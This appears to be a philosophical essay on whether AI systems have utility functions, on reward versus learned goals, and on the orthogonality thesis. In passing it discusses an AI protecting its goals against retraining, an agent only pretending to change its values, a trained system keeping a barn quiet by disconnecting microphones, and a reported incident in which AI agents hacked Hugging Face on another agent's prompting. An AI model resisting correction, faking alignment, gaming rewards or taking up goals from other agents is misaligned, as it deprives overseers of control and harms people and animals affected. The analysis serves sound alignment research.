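Suppose an electrician crosses two wires in the controller that regulates the temperature of a livestock barn. The controller then turns on the heaters when the barn is hot and the fans when it is cold, and thousands of animals suffer. Nobody would conclude that the controller likes suffering, even though it perfectly maximises some utility function.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained how to construct such a utility function in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). A policy is a rule that determines what a system does after any sequence of observations and actions. We give utility 1 to every complete history in which all the controller's actions fit its policy, and 0 to every other history. If the barn is hot in the first hour and cold in the second, there are four possible histories.

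| First hour (hot) | Second hour (cold) | Fits the policy? | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaters | Fans | Yes | 1 |
| Heaters | Heaters | No | 0 |
| Fans | Fans | No | 0 |
| Fans | Heaters | No | 0 |

Following the policy leads to a history with utility 1 whatever the weather, so the policy's expected utility is 1, and no policy can do better. The same construction works for a correctly wired controller or a rock.

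Shah's version gives a point for each action that fits the policy, which works as long as the run cannot end early. Suppose a machine's policy is to switch itself off at the second of 100 steps. Following the policy earns 2 points, but deviating once and then following it could earn 99. Scoring whole histories instead of individual actions avoids this problem.

By the definition used so far, the controller gives its actual history a very high value, because that history has a value of 1 and all the others have a value of 0. But the controller's policy would still be the best one if we replaced the zeros with any numbers below 1, such as 0.999 and −50. We could distinguish these functions only by the controller's choices between gambles on whole histories, and it never faces such gambles.

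Even the candidate who paid $60 to end up with her original contract maximises some utility function over whole histories, since she might like going round the circle. Broome worried about this kind of redescription. We could instead require utility to depend only on a snapshot of the world at one time. Shah objects that snapshots leave out things we care about. For example, a snapshot of a happy world where everyone was once tortured and then lost all trace of it might be identical to one of a world where nobody was tortured. Shah also argues that we have no reason to assume an AI's utility function would be limited to snapshots.

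Shah concludes that a system can maximise expected utility without having goals in any ordinary sense. One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches. A trader cannot exploit it, because it doesn't respond to offers. Shah argues that the robot could still be intelligent, because part of it could predict the world very accurately without affecting what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that doesn't follow from the theorem.

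Shah uses the same point against the argument that even a slight error in a powerful AI's utility function would be catastrophic. If the function scores whole histories, a slight error might mean giving 1 instead of 0 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. Errors become dangerous when they concern a high-level concept, such as whether animals' pain counts. Utility functions built from such concepts are a small and unusual subset of the possible ones.

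### Wanting suffering or failing to prevent it

Shah's construction treats whatever a system does as exactly what it wants. If we allow for mistakes, behaviour becomes even harder to interpret.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both parts from it.

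Suppose R measures the animals' comfort on a hot day, so −R measures their discomfort. A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner picks the one with the lowest.

| | Reward function R | Reward function −R |
|---|---|---|
| Fans | 1 | −1 |
| Heaters | −1 | 1 |
| Greedy planner chooses | Fans | Heaters |
| Anti-greedy planner chooses | Heaters | Fans |

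If the controller turns on the heaters, it could be a competent sadist that maximises −R or a well-wisher that somehow minimises R. If it turns on the fans, it could be a competent well-wisher that maximises R or a sadist that somehow minimises −R. None of these agents needs a false belief, unlike the deluded sadist who gives a prisoner water.

More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and both explanations fit all of that behavior. Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

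Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation, cannot show whether an agent values or disvalues suffering. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose a short program describes a planner p and a reward function R. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat its negative, so that −p with −R produces the same behavior as p with R. We can describe −p and −R by adding an instruction that reverses both signs, and its length doesn't depend on how complicated p and R are. The same instruction turns −p and −R back into p and R, so the two explanations are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language.

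Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanations. One of the simplest has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. This describes the controller well, since it has no preferences, but would imply that a human wants nothing. Another simple explanation gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does, which would imply that a human never makes a mistake. A realistic account of a person must describe her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes realistic accounts more complex, though they do not claim to have proved it.

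One could reply that an anti-greedy planner with reward function R wants the opposite of R, since choosing the lowest R is the same as choosing the highest −R. This seems right if preferences are dispositions to choose, in which case the two explanations describe the same agent. It is less convincing if preferences are judgements that explain choices, because judging one option better could lead an agent to choose the other. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the reply a *normative assumption*, an assumption about rewards or rationality that we cannot learn from behaviour alone. They think people often agree about one another's motives because people share such assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity is one example.

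The reply also doesn't settle less extreme cases. Suppose a machine gives 95 patients the right dose of a painkiller and five a harmful one. Its goal may be to relieve everyone's pain, in which case the five harmful doses were mistakes, or it may be to relieve 95 people and hurt five. Treating everything the machine does as intended would turn every malfunction into a preference, while treating every harmful act as a mistake would make it impossible to discover an abhorrent preference.

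False beliefs create a similar problem even for an agent that plans perfectly. Levine describes an experiment in which an agent chooses between two treatments and a hidden condition determines which works. Suppose treatment X cures a patient exactly when the condition is present, and treatment Y cures 60% of patients either way. The experimenter sets the probability of the condition to α and tells the agent. An agent that knows the facts and wants to cure people uses X when α is above 0.6. If we know it wants to cure people, we can learn what it believes about the treatments from the value of α at which it switches.

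Now suppose another agent uses X only when α is *below* 0.6. It may know the facts and want patients to stay ill. Or it may want to cure them but believe that X works only when the condition is absent and that Y cures 40%. It would then expect X to do better when 1 − α is above 0.4, that is, when α is below 0.6. Either kind of agent would make the same choice at every value of α. As Levine notes, we cannot infer both an agent's goal and its beliefs about the world from its behaviour without further assumptions.

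### Do capable agents have to be coherent?

One could also argue that any sufficiently capable agent will satisfy the axioms, and so have a utility function, because an agent that violated them would lose things it wanted. People discussing AI safety often attribute this conclusion to "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available.

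The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't cover what happens to agents that violate its axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill this gap, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

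Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. Suppose an agent has no preference between a world with great art (A) and a world with great science (B). It prefers A+, a slightly improved A, to A, but still has no preference between A+ and B. The agent is not indifferent between A and B, because if it were, the small improvement would make it prefer A+ to B.

A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering to swap A+ for B and then B for A. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+. Thornley suggests preventing this with a policy of never choosing an option the agent likes less than one it previously turned down. The agent can then accept B, but must refuse A because it gave up A+.

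The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and a critic can ask why an option the agent can no longer have should affect its choice now. But Thornley needs to show only one way for an agent with incomplete preferences to avoid the loss. A commenter on *there are no coherence theorems* thought Thornley needed a stronger argument against completeness. That seems fair if the aim is to predict what advanced systems will be like, because an agent that could safely have incomplete preferences might have complete ones anyway.

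An agent with incomplete preferences may have no single value for mass suffering. We can represent some such agents by several utility functions, and count the agent as preferring one option to another only when all the functions agree.

| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| S, mass suffering | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| E, an empty world | 1 | 1 |
| F, a flourishing world | 0 | 0 |

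The agent prefers E to F, but has no preference between S and either of them. Adding music worth 5 to S on both functions would not create one, because S would then be worth 1,005 on one function and −995 on the other. There is no yes-or-no answer to whether this agent gives mass suffering a very high value.

Incomplete preferences are not necessarily reassuring. If the agent must choose between S and E, its preferences permit either, so it might choose S because S came first on a list. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a rule for such cases or ensure that no function in the set ranked S highly.

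Some designs might naturally produce incomplete preferences. Thornley suggested this about an AI that pursues a goal only through plans that pass a validation check. Such an AI has to prefer some valid plans to others, or it would be useless. Suppose it prefers plan A+ to plan A if both pass, but has no preference between either of them and having no valid plan. This lack of preference cannot be indifference, because if the AI were indifferent between each plan and having no valid plan, it would, by transitivity, also be indifferent between A+ and A.

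Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximises expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks its failure teaches us something about how to model such systems. One difficulty is that a money pump causes losses only if someone makes the required series of offers. A machine that never trades with strangers can have circular preferences for years without loss. Even if it sometimes loses a little, fixing its preferences might use more resources than it would save. Shah allows for this, and claims only that we should not expect to notice any *exploitable* failures in an agent much more intelligent than we are.

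### The limits of calculation and the effect of context

Even an agent that tried to maximise expected utility could seldom do so exactly. Suppose a machine receives one of two readings at each of ten steps and then takes one of two actions. It might have to act after any of 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰ = 2,046 sequences of readings, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, a number with more than 600 digits. A real machine has to use shortcuts, and where they fail, it will not act as it would if it maximised expected utility.

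Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. He compares that picture with active inference, a model from neuroscience that describes a goal as a probability distribution over what the agent observes. For instance, a creature that strongly expects a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. It also seeks information directly, as a substitute for planning far ahead that takes less computation.

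Changing the model still does not remove abhorrent goals. Suppose an agent's goal assigns a probability of 0.999 to seeing suffering and 0.001 to seeing none. The agent will find a world without suffering surprising and, apart from its interest in information, will act to increase suffering. Levine translates between the two models by treating the logarithm of each probability as a utility, which makes the utility of seeing suffering about 6.9 higher than that of seeing none.

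*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors, argues more broadly that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and that the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than with someone's preferences.

The emphasis on roles also suggests a problem with attributing one fixed utility function to a system. A language model may write a persuasive defence of torture when asked for a villain's speech, but refuse to explain how to torture a real prisoner. We could fit a single function to both responses by including the request in the outcome, but if we added a detail for every awkward case, we could again fit a function to any behaviour.

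A real case from July 2026 raises a similar problem. Hundreds of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Levine, they adopted this goal from another AI agent, and no human supplied it. The goal helps explain what they did during the attack, but this doesn't mean that each agent had always given hacking the site a high value. They might have pursued something quite different given other messages.

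### Reward in training and the goals of the trained system

Designers can't work out a system's goals just by knowing the reward function they used to train it. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses this function to score the system's actions and changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The reward is therefore part of the training process, and the trained system may not represent the reward function, let alone try to maximise it.

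Levine notes that a system often does not adopt its reward function as its goal, especially when conditions after training differ from those during training. He cites Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) and experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right.

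An abhorrent reward function does not show that the trained system has an abhorrent goal, and the same is true of humane ones. Suppose designers reward an AI system that manages a barn whenever its sensors detect no sounds of distress. The trained system might try to make the animals comfortable, or it might try to keep the barn quiet, even by disconnecting the microphones. Or it might have no aim at all, only habits that worked during training. All three systems could earn perfect scores, so a reward function that penalizes distress would not show that the system disvalues suffering.

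The distinction applies to good reward functions as well as bad ones. Proving that a reward function was coherent, bounded and humane would show that the designers' scoring rule had those properties, not that the system's goals did. Levine thinks a theory that could predict a system's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance in AI safety.

### What the model is good for

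Defenders of utility functions usually mean something narrower than fitting a function to every movement of a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) begins with the proverb that matters of taste cannot be disputed, so if you like pineapple on your pizza and someone else likes onions, neither of you is wrong. Yudkowsky then asks how circular preferences differ. In this approach, we start with an agent that cares about certain outcomes and ask how it would have to choose to get them. This excludes the twitching robot, because it doesn't care about outcomes.

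Training can supply that condition. If designers reward a system for where it ends up and penalize it for wasted steps, training will tend to remove habits of running in circles. A system could in principle value running in circles for its own sake, but it would score badly in this training. Levine adds that competition may select against agents that others can exploit, even if nobody designed them to be coherent.

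Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah along related lines. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She claims there is a force towards such behaviour, which is weaker than a guarantee of it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) likewise accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but finds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

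Shah agrees that a system with an explicit utility function would usually behave as if it had goals, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. He also thinks that powerful agents should look coherent to us, since they could notice any failure that we could. But he denies that intelligence alone makes an agent goal-directed. The dispute is therefore largely about how people will build and train AI systems, which the axioms cannot settle.

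Simplicity also explains why some fitted functions are informative and others are not. To write down Shah's function for the barn controller, we must already know what the controller will do in every situation, so the function only restates that behaviour and predicts nothing new. The description "it keeps the barn at 20°C" is short, yet it predicts what a correctly wired controller will do on a day we have never observed. However, simplicity cannot distinguish a reversed planner with reversed rewards from the original pair.

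Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure this difference. In one version, they generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy's score is the probability that the second method produces it divided by the probability that the first does. If both methods are used equally often and a classifier is 80% sure that a policy came from the second, the score is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. They also propose a more demanding version with sparse rewards, which are given in only a few places, so the agent has to plan ahead.

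Xu and Rivera tested the idea on 10,000 randomly generated toy environments. The best sign of a goal-directed policy was that it kept the agent in place less often. They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2 on maths problems, grading some on a single word or word fragment in each text and others on every one. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart, even on a second set of problems. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The language-model test shows that a classifier can detect how a model was trained, but not that it can detect what the model is trying to do. A high score also doesn't show which goal a policy serves, since maximising suffering can take as much planning as minimising it.

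The model can be useful even if no existing system fits it. If we stipulate an agent's utilities, as in the running example, we can work out exactly which risks it will take. Physicists learn about real slopes by imagining frictionless ones, and we can similarly learn what would happen if a system had a given goal and optimised strongly for it. But this isn't evidence that any particular system has that goal.

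### Evidence for an abhorrent goal

Suppose a modern AI system now runs the barn, and the animals keep suffering. We could fit a utility function that gives their suffering a high value. To do more than redescribe what happened, we should write down a short function first and then test whether it predicts what the system does in situations we didn't use to choose the function.

We could then change what its actions do. Levine imagines someone connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat sends its signal for heat, which turns on the air conditioner and makes the room colder. The controller with crossed wires would fail in the same way, because uncrossing them would make the animals comfortable. A system that wanted the animals to suffer would respond differently. If the heaters stopped working, it might shut the vents,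 and if someone opened the vents, it might cut off the water.

Such persistence would show that the system was steering towards some outcome, but that outcome might not be suffering. The system might be trying to avoid the expense of ventilation. As with the agent that sought steel, we could test this by offering the system a painless method that costs no more.

We would also have to rule out that the system means well but is mistaken, for example because it believes that hot animals are happy. A well-meaning system should change what it does when given good evidence that the animals are in pain. If it understood the evidence and carried on, it would be much less plausible that it meant well. This test assumes that the system learns from evidence and acts on what it learns, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot do without assumptions of this kind. We should therefore test this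 assumption separately, for example by checking whether the system corrects its mistakes when no animals are involved.

Transcripts of the system's reasoning might show whether it treats the pain of the animals in the barn as an aim, an unwanted side effect or something irrelevant. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack read similar transcripts, in which the agents reasoned to themselves about how to carry it out. But Levine warns that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, and a transcript may not record everything that influenced a choice.

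Even then, we would know only that the system prefers more suffering to less. To find out whether it values suffering very highly, we would have to see what it gives up to get more of it. If it shut the vents when that was free but left them open to save a few cents, it would place little value on suffering.

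## Whether an intelligent agent would keep an abhorrent goal

Even if tests like these showed that the system running the barn valued the animals' suffering very highly, it might lose that goal as it learned more and thought harder, as cruel people occasionally do. Whether it would is disputed. Some objections imply that a highly intelligent agent with an abhorrent goal is impossible. Others allow that such an agent could exist but predict that it would drop the goal on reflection. Still others claim only that people are unlikely to build one.

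### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and doesn't claim that every intelligent agent would be rational in a fuller sense. Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

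The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also distinguishes what is logically possible from what is easy to build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the thesis a modest, practical reading, as roughly the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

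Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that the agent needs twenty years to check. Causing as much suffering as possible seems to be neither kind of goal. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. For agents that humans could build, he claims only that high intelligence constrains their goals very little.

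In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for every tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be any more complicated, inefficient or twisted than the goal itself requires. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false. For example, an agent might keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot might also make it bad at science. Neither form covers impossible tasks, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

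### Planning for any goal

Yudkowsky starts his main argument by supposing that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out which policy would yield the most paperclips. This is a question of fact, and we could answer it without thinking that paperclips matter. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer it in the same way.

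The same seems true of suffering. Suppose a hospital's AI system predicts that three treatments would change a patient's pain by −5, +2 and +9. A program that minimizes pain would choose the first treatment, and one that maximizes pain would choose the third. Making the predictions is the difficult part, and both programs can use the same ones. Reversing the sign of a utility function therefore seems to preserve an agent's skill as well as its coherence, at least if the agent only predicts and chooses.

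A sadist that cared about nothing but suffering need not fall behind for lack of curiosity, because it could see as well as we can that science is useful. It would study electricity or economics to further its goal, and would cooperate with people for as long as that helped.

Formal models support the same conclusion. Researchers can specify agents that will accept any utility function. Hutter's AIXI, for example, will pursue whatever reward signal we give it. Such agents are counterexamples to any claim that every possible mind must want a particular thing. However, these models need impossible amounts of computing power. According to the Arbital article, by early 2017 researchers had also described agents that could reason about themselves and keep their goals, but the computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. Yudkowsky replies that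 nobody has given a reason why agents that maximise happiness should have efficient versions when agents that maximise paperclips do not.

Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, thought this left too much open. He agreed that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, but said this doesn't show which goals an agent can pursue efficiently. He raised the possibility that powerful systems can efficiently pursue only goals about their own sense data. That would count equally against an agent that wanted others to suffer and one that wanted to prevent their suffering, since both care about the world beyond their sensors. Christiano thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the exception to this limit.

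He also thought a small handicap would matter little. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5% disadvantage still wins about 48% of the time.

A cruder argument is that there are so many possible minds that at least one must have any given goal. A commenter objected that there are infinitely many integers, yet none has two different prime factorisations. Yudkowsky accepts that the argument is too weak to stand alone, since it would equally support the claim that some possible brilliant minds think 2 + 2 = 5.

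Armstrong instead considers what denying the thesis would imply. If no efficient agent could have a certain goal, a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail even with a million years and vast resources. It would also be impossible to build an oracle, an AI system that accurately predicts the consequences of any action. We could connect an oracle to a less intelligent system that asked which action would cause the most suffering and then carried it out, and the combined system would pursue suffering with great intelligence.

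Armstrong points out that people have organised the logistics of genocides because it was their job. Their own goal was a salary, but he suggests that a designer could combine employer and employee in one system with the employer's goal and the employee's skill. This supports the claim that an intelligent agent could have an abhorrent goal, but it doesn't show what would happen if the agent could reconsider that goal.

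### Why an agent would protect its goal

In Yudkowsky's example of an agent that can change its own goals, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he knows he would kill some if he took the pill, so he refuses. It makes no difference that he would be glad afterwards to have taken it.

Suppose a sadistic agent is offered a pill that would make it compassionate. It expects to cause 1,000 people to suffer if it refuses and none if it accepts. It prefers the outcome with more victims, so it refuses. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives a similar example of a footballer who wants his team to win. Losing this goal would make his team less likely to win, since he might join the other side.

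Bostrom uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to protect its final goals from change. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already predicted this tendency in 2008, as one of several drives that almost any goal-directed system would have. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates his reasoning that nobody would need to program these drives in.

The argument applies only to final goals. A torturer who thinks that torture prevents crime has a reason to stop when he learns that it doesn't. Bostrom also lists four situations in which an agent might change a final goal deliberately:

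- It wants others to trust it, and they can see what its goals are.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store than it is worth.

A Caligula who also wanted to become kinder might therefore take the pill. Bostrom compares this to deciding to have a child. People may not care much about children when they decide, but they expect to love their own child for its own sake.

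An agent may also have a reason to keep a goal but be unable to keep it. It may not foresee how an experience will change the goal, or engineers may retrain it against its will. A commenter on the Arbital article noted that the Gandhi argument shows that agents will try to preserve their goals, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while preserving them.

### The moral realist's prediction

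Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. A realist might argue that the badness of suffering is one of these truths, and that a good enough reasoner would discover it, just as it would discover mathematical truths that it cannot see or touch. On this view, the reasoner would then want to prevent suffering.

If moral understanding necessarily motivates anyone who has it, an agent that knew all the moral facts could not have Caligula's goal. If it only tends to motivate people, such an agent is possible but probably unstable.

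Bostrom replies that an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral facts. One reason a mind might master calculus but fail at ethics is that mathematical mistakes spoil plans, while moral mistakes need not. A sadist who thought that 2 + 2 = 5 would build the wrong number of cages, but one who merely didn't think suffering was bad would still build the right number. Training or competition that rewards good planning would correct the mathematical error but might leave the moral one alone. The sadist would probably study moral philosophy to predict and manipulate people, but that only requires knowing what people believe about right and wrong.

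The realist's last step, from knowing what is right to wanting to do it, is also open to doubt. Many philosophers accept moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's article pointed out, this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because an agent without such motivation may not be making moral judgements. A conflict requires the stronger claim that moral truths motivate every mind capable of understanding them.

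A defender of the stronger claim can insist that the sadist doesn't truly understand that suffering is bad, even if it can predict everything we will ever say on the subject. But then a very capable agent can do without "true understanding". Bostrom adds that even if moral beliefs always have some influence, a strong enough desire could override them. Dung also rejects the argument from realism and internalism, and expects that a superintelligent system would usually keep a harmful final goal whatever its capacity for moral judgement.

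We therefore can't predict from realism alone whether Caligula would keep his goal. A realist can think he is objectively wrong and still expect him not to change.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the thesis without relying on moral truths. It calls a complete separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is an argument about which agents are likely. However, these needs are the organism's own, and a parasite's needs include harming its host. Bostrom agrees that we can expect an evolved alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring, but he denies that an artificial mind has to care about any of them.

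### Instrumental and general intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it but deny that it supports the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument also assumes that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". A system that escaped human control would need *general* intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

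Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. They ask why a program that can think of these things couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to draw a line between the two kinds of thought.

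One possible reason for drawing the line there is that the thought about bribery helps the program win, while the thought that winning is unimportant doesn't. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to a general who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Yet their general still judges each battle by whether it helps to win the war, and she could do this very well without ever asking whether the war was worth winning.

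They say the program is also supposed to lack the thought that stabbing a human hurts and should therefore be avoided. A sadist would need to know that stabbing hurts in order to plan, but would conclude from this that it should be done.

Müller and Cannon can answer that people question their goals, revise them and act on the result, so we should expect a more intelligent agent to be able to as well. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that an agent would keep an abhorrent goal, though not to the claim that it could have one. But people usually revise a goal because it conflicts with something else they care about. A cruel man may love his daughter and be ashamed when she finds out what he does. An agent that cared only about suffering could ask whether suffering was worth pursuing, but it would care about nothing else that could give it a reason to stop.

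Müller and Cannon consider the reply that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They complain that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this relativism. But the argument from Gandhi's pill doesn't depend on relativism. Even if the sadist's goal were objectively worse than compassion, the sadist would still refuse the pill because compassion leads to fewer victims.

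*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" only for asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, and treats it as separable from intelligence. This clarifies the vocabulary but doesn't settle whether a system clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise.

### Working out what a goal means

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that designers could not settle every detail of a complicated goal in advance, so an agent would have to work out its final goal for itself, and that this would push it towards ethics. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves it unclear whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left to clip. A goal of maximising suffering is surely no clearer, since an agent would have to decide whether it covered insects, simulated people or mild boredom.

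Petersen proposes that an agent can correct its goal by looking for the version that fits best with its other aims and beliefs. He calls this fit coherence, though it demands more than the four axioms do. His proposal is meant to solve a dilemma. If the agent corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, but if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary.

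Petersen then extends the search to other agents. A coherent plan needs the cooperation of one's future selves. Software that can copy itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, so it should treat its descendants' goals as continuous with its own. By the same reasoning, its goal continues the goals of its designers. It can therefore work out that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, not a planet covered in useless ones. If the designer was a malicious scientist, her goals were in turn connected to other people's. The agent ends up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

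The step from understanding the designers' goals to sharing them seems weak. We understand that evolution gave us sexual desire because it led to children, but many of us use contraception without feeling that we have misunderstood our own goals.

An agent can also be unsure what its goal is without becoming any kinder. Petersen discusses a design in which an agent averages over its guesses about the right utility function. Suppose it is 60% confident that it should maximise human suffering, and 40% confident that animals count equally. It can choose between these plans:

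| Plan | Humans harmed | Animals harmed | Value if only humans count | Value if animals count too | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 130 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses plan B. Learning more about its goal might lead it to choose plan A instead, but it prefers either plan to doing nothing under both guesses. To become humane, it would also have to consider the possibility that it should *prevent* suffering. If it counted each victim equally under every guess, it would still prefer plan A to doing nothing until it thought this possibility more than 50% likely. Petersen would say that the goals of its designers and of other people provide the evidence it needs. Those goals may be evidence for an agent trying to find out what humanity wants, but not for one trying to find out how best to be cruel.

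Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligent agents will automatically be ethical. He admits that Gibbard's coherent Caligula makes it controversial to derive ethics from coherence alone, and that his argument may not apply to goals simple enough to specify in advance, such as maximising the number of objects of an exact shape and alloy. He allows that an intelligent agent could have an abhorrent goal, but thinks this is less likely than Bostrom does, because an agent that had to learn its goal might learn a better one.

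### Gaining from a change of goal

An agent might also give up part of its goal because doing so serves that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops Omohundro's suggestion that an agent could change its utility function to influence how others treat it. For this to work, the change must usually serve the agent's present goal, the agent must care how others will treat it, and the others must be able to see at least part of its utility function.

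Suppose an agent wants as many victims as possible but has powerful neighbours who dislike cruelty. If it keeps this goal, it has a 10% chance of surviving to create 1,000 victims. If it gives the neighbours' wishes more weight in its utility function, it has a 90% chance of surviving but would create only 200. Changing its utility function raises the expected number of victims from 100 to 180, so the agent makes the change. Its goal is then really different, because it no longer wants the other 800 victims.

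If the neighbours demanded a change that left no victims, the sadist would do better to take its 10% chance. Promising to behave would not help, because the neighbours would know that the sadist would break its promise as soon as it safely could. The sadist would most like to only pretend to change, but Miller and colleagues expect other agents to realise this and look for evidence that is hard to fake.

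A series of changes to its utility function can take an agent further from its original goal than it would have agreed to go at the start. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks, and they seal it by both adopting a utility function that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a third agent, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values.

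Suppose war would leave 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks, and surrender would leave 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The shared function gives war a value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 and surrender a value of ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, so both agents surrender. The former paperclip lover now hates paperclips, although war would have scored higher under its original goal. In the same way, a sadist could end up wanting to prevent suffering, or a humane agent to cause it. An agent that foresaw this could make its new utility function penalise any later change that would be unacceptable under its original goal.

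How much of its original goal an agent keeps depends on its environment. An agent far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to please anyone, and Miller and his co-authors think the orthogonality thesis applies to it in full. An agent with a few serious rivals would probably compromise. If many equally advanced agents were fighting for scarce resources and could not agree to limit the competition, each would have to give up nearly everything except what helped it survive and influence the others.

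Miller and his co-authors therefore allow that an intelligent agent could have an abhorrent goal, but deny that such a goal is stable in every environment. (They call the claim that it is stable in every environment the "strong" orthogonality thesis, though Yudkowsky uses that term differently.) They also don't predict that competition makes agents kind. Competition favours loyalty towards useful allies and revenge against enemies even when it harms the avenger, but animals in a barn can offer neither help nor threats, so no agent needs to change its utility function for their sake.

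### What would settle the question

One clear example would be enough to show that an intelligent agent can have an abhorrent goal, but showing that none can would require an argument that covers every possible design, including the formal models that leave the utility function unspecified.

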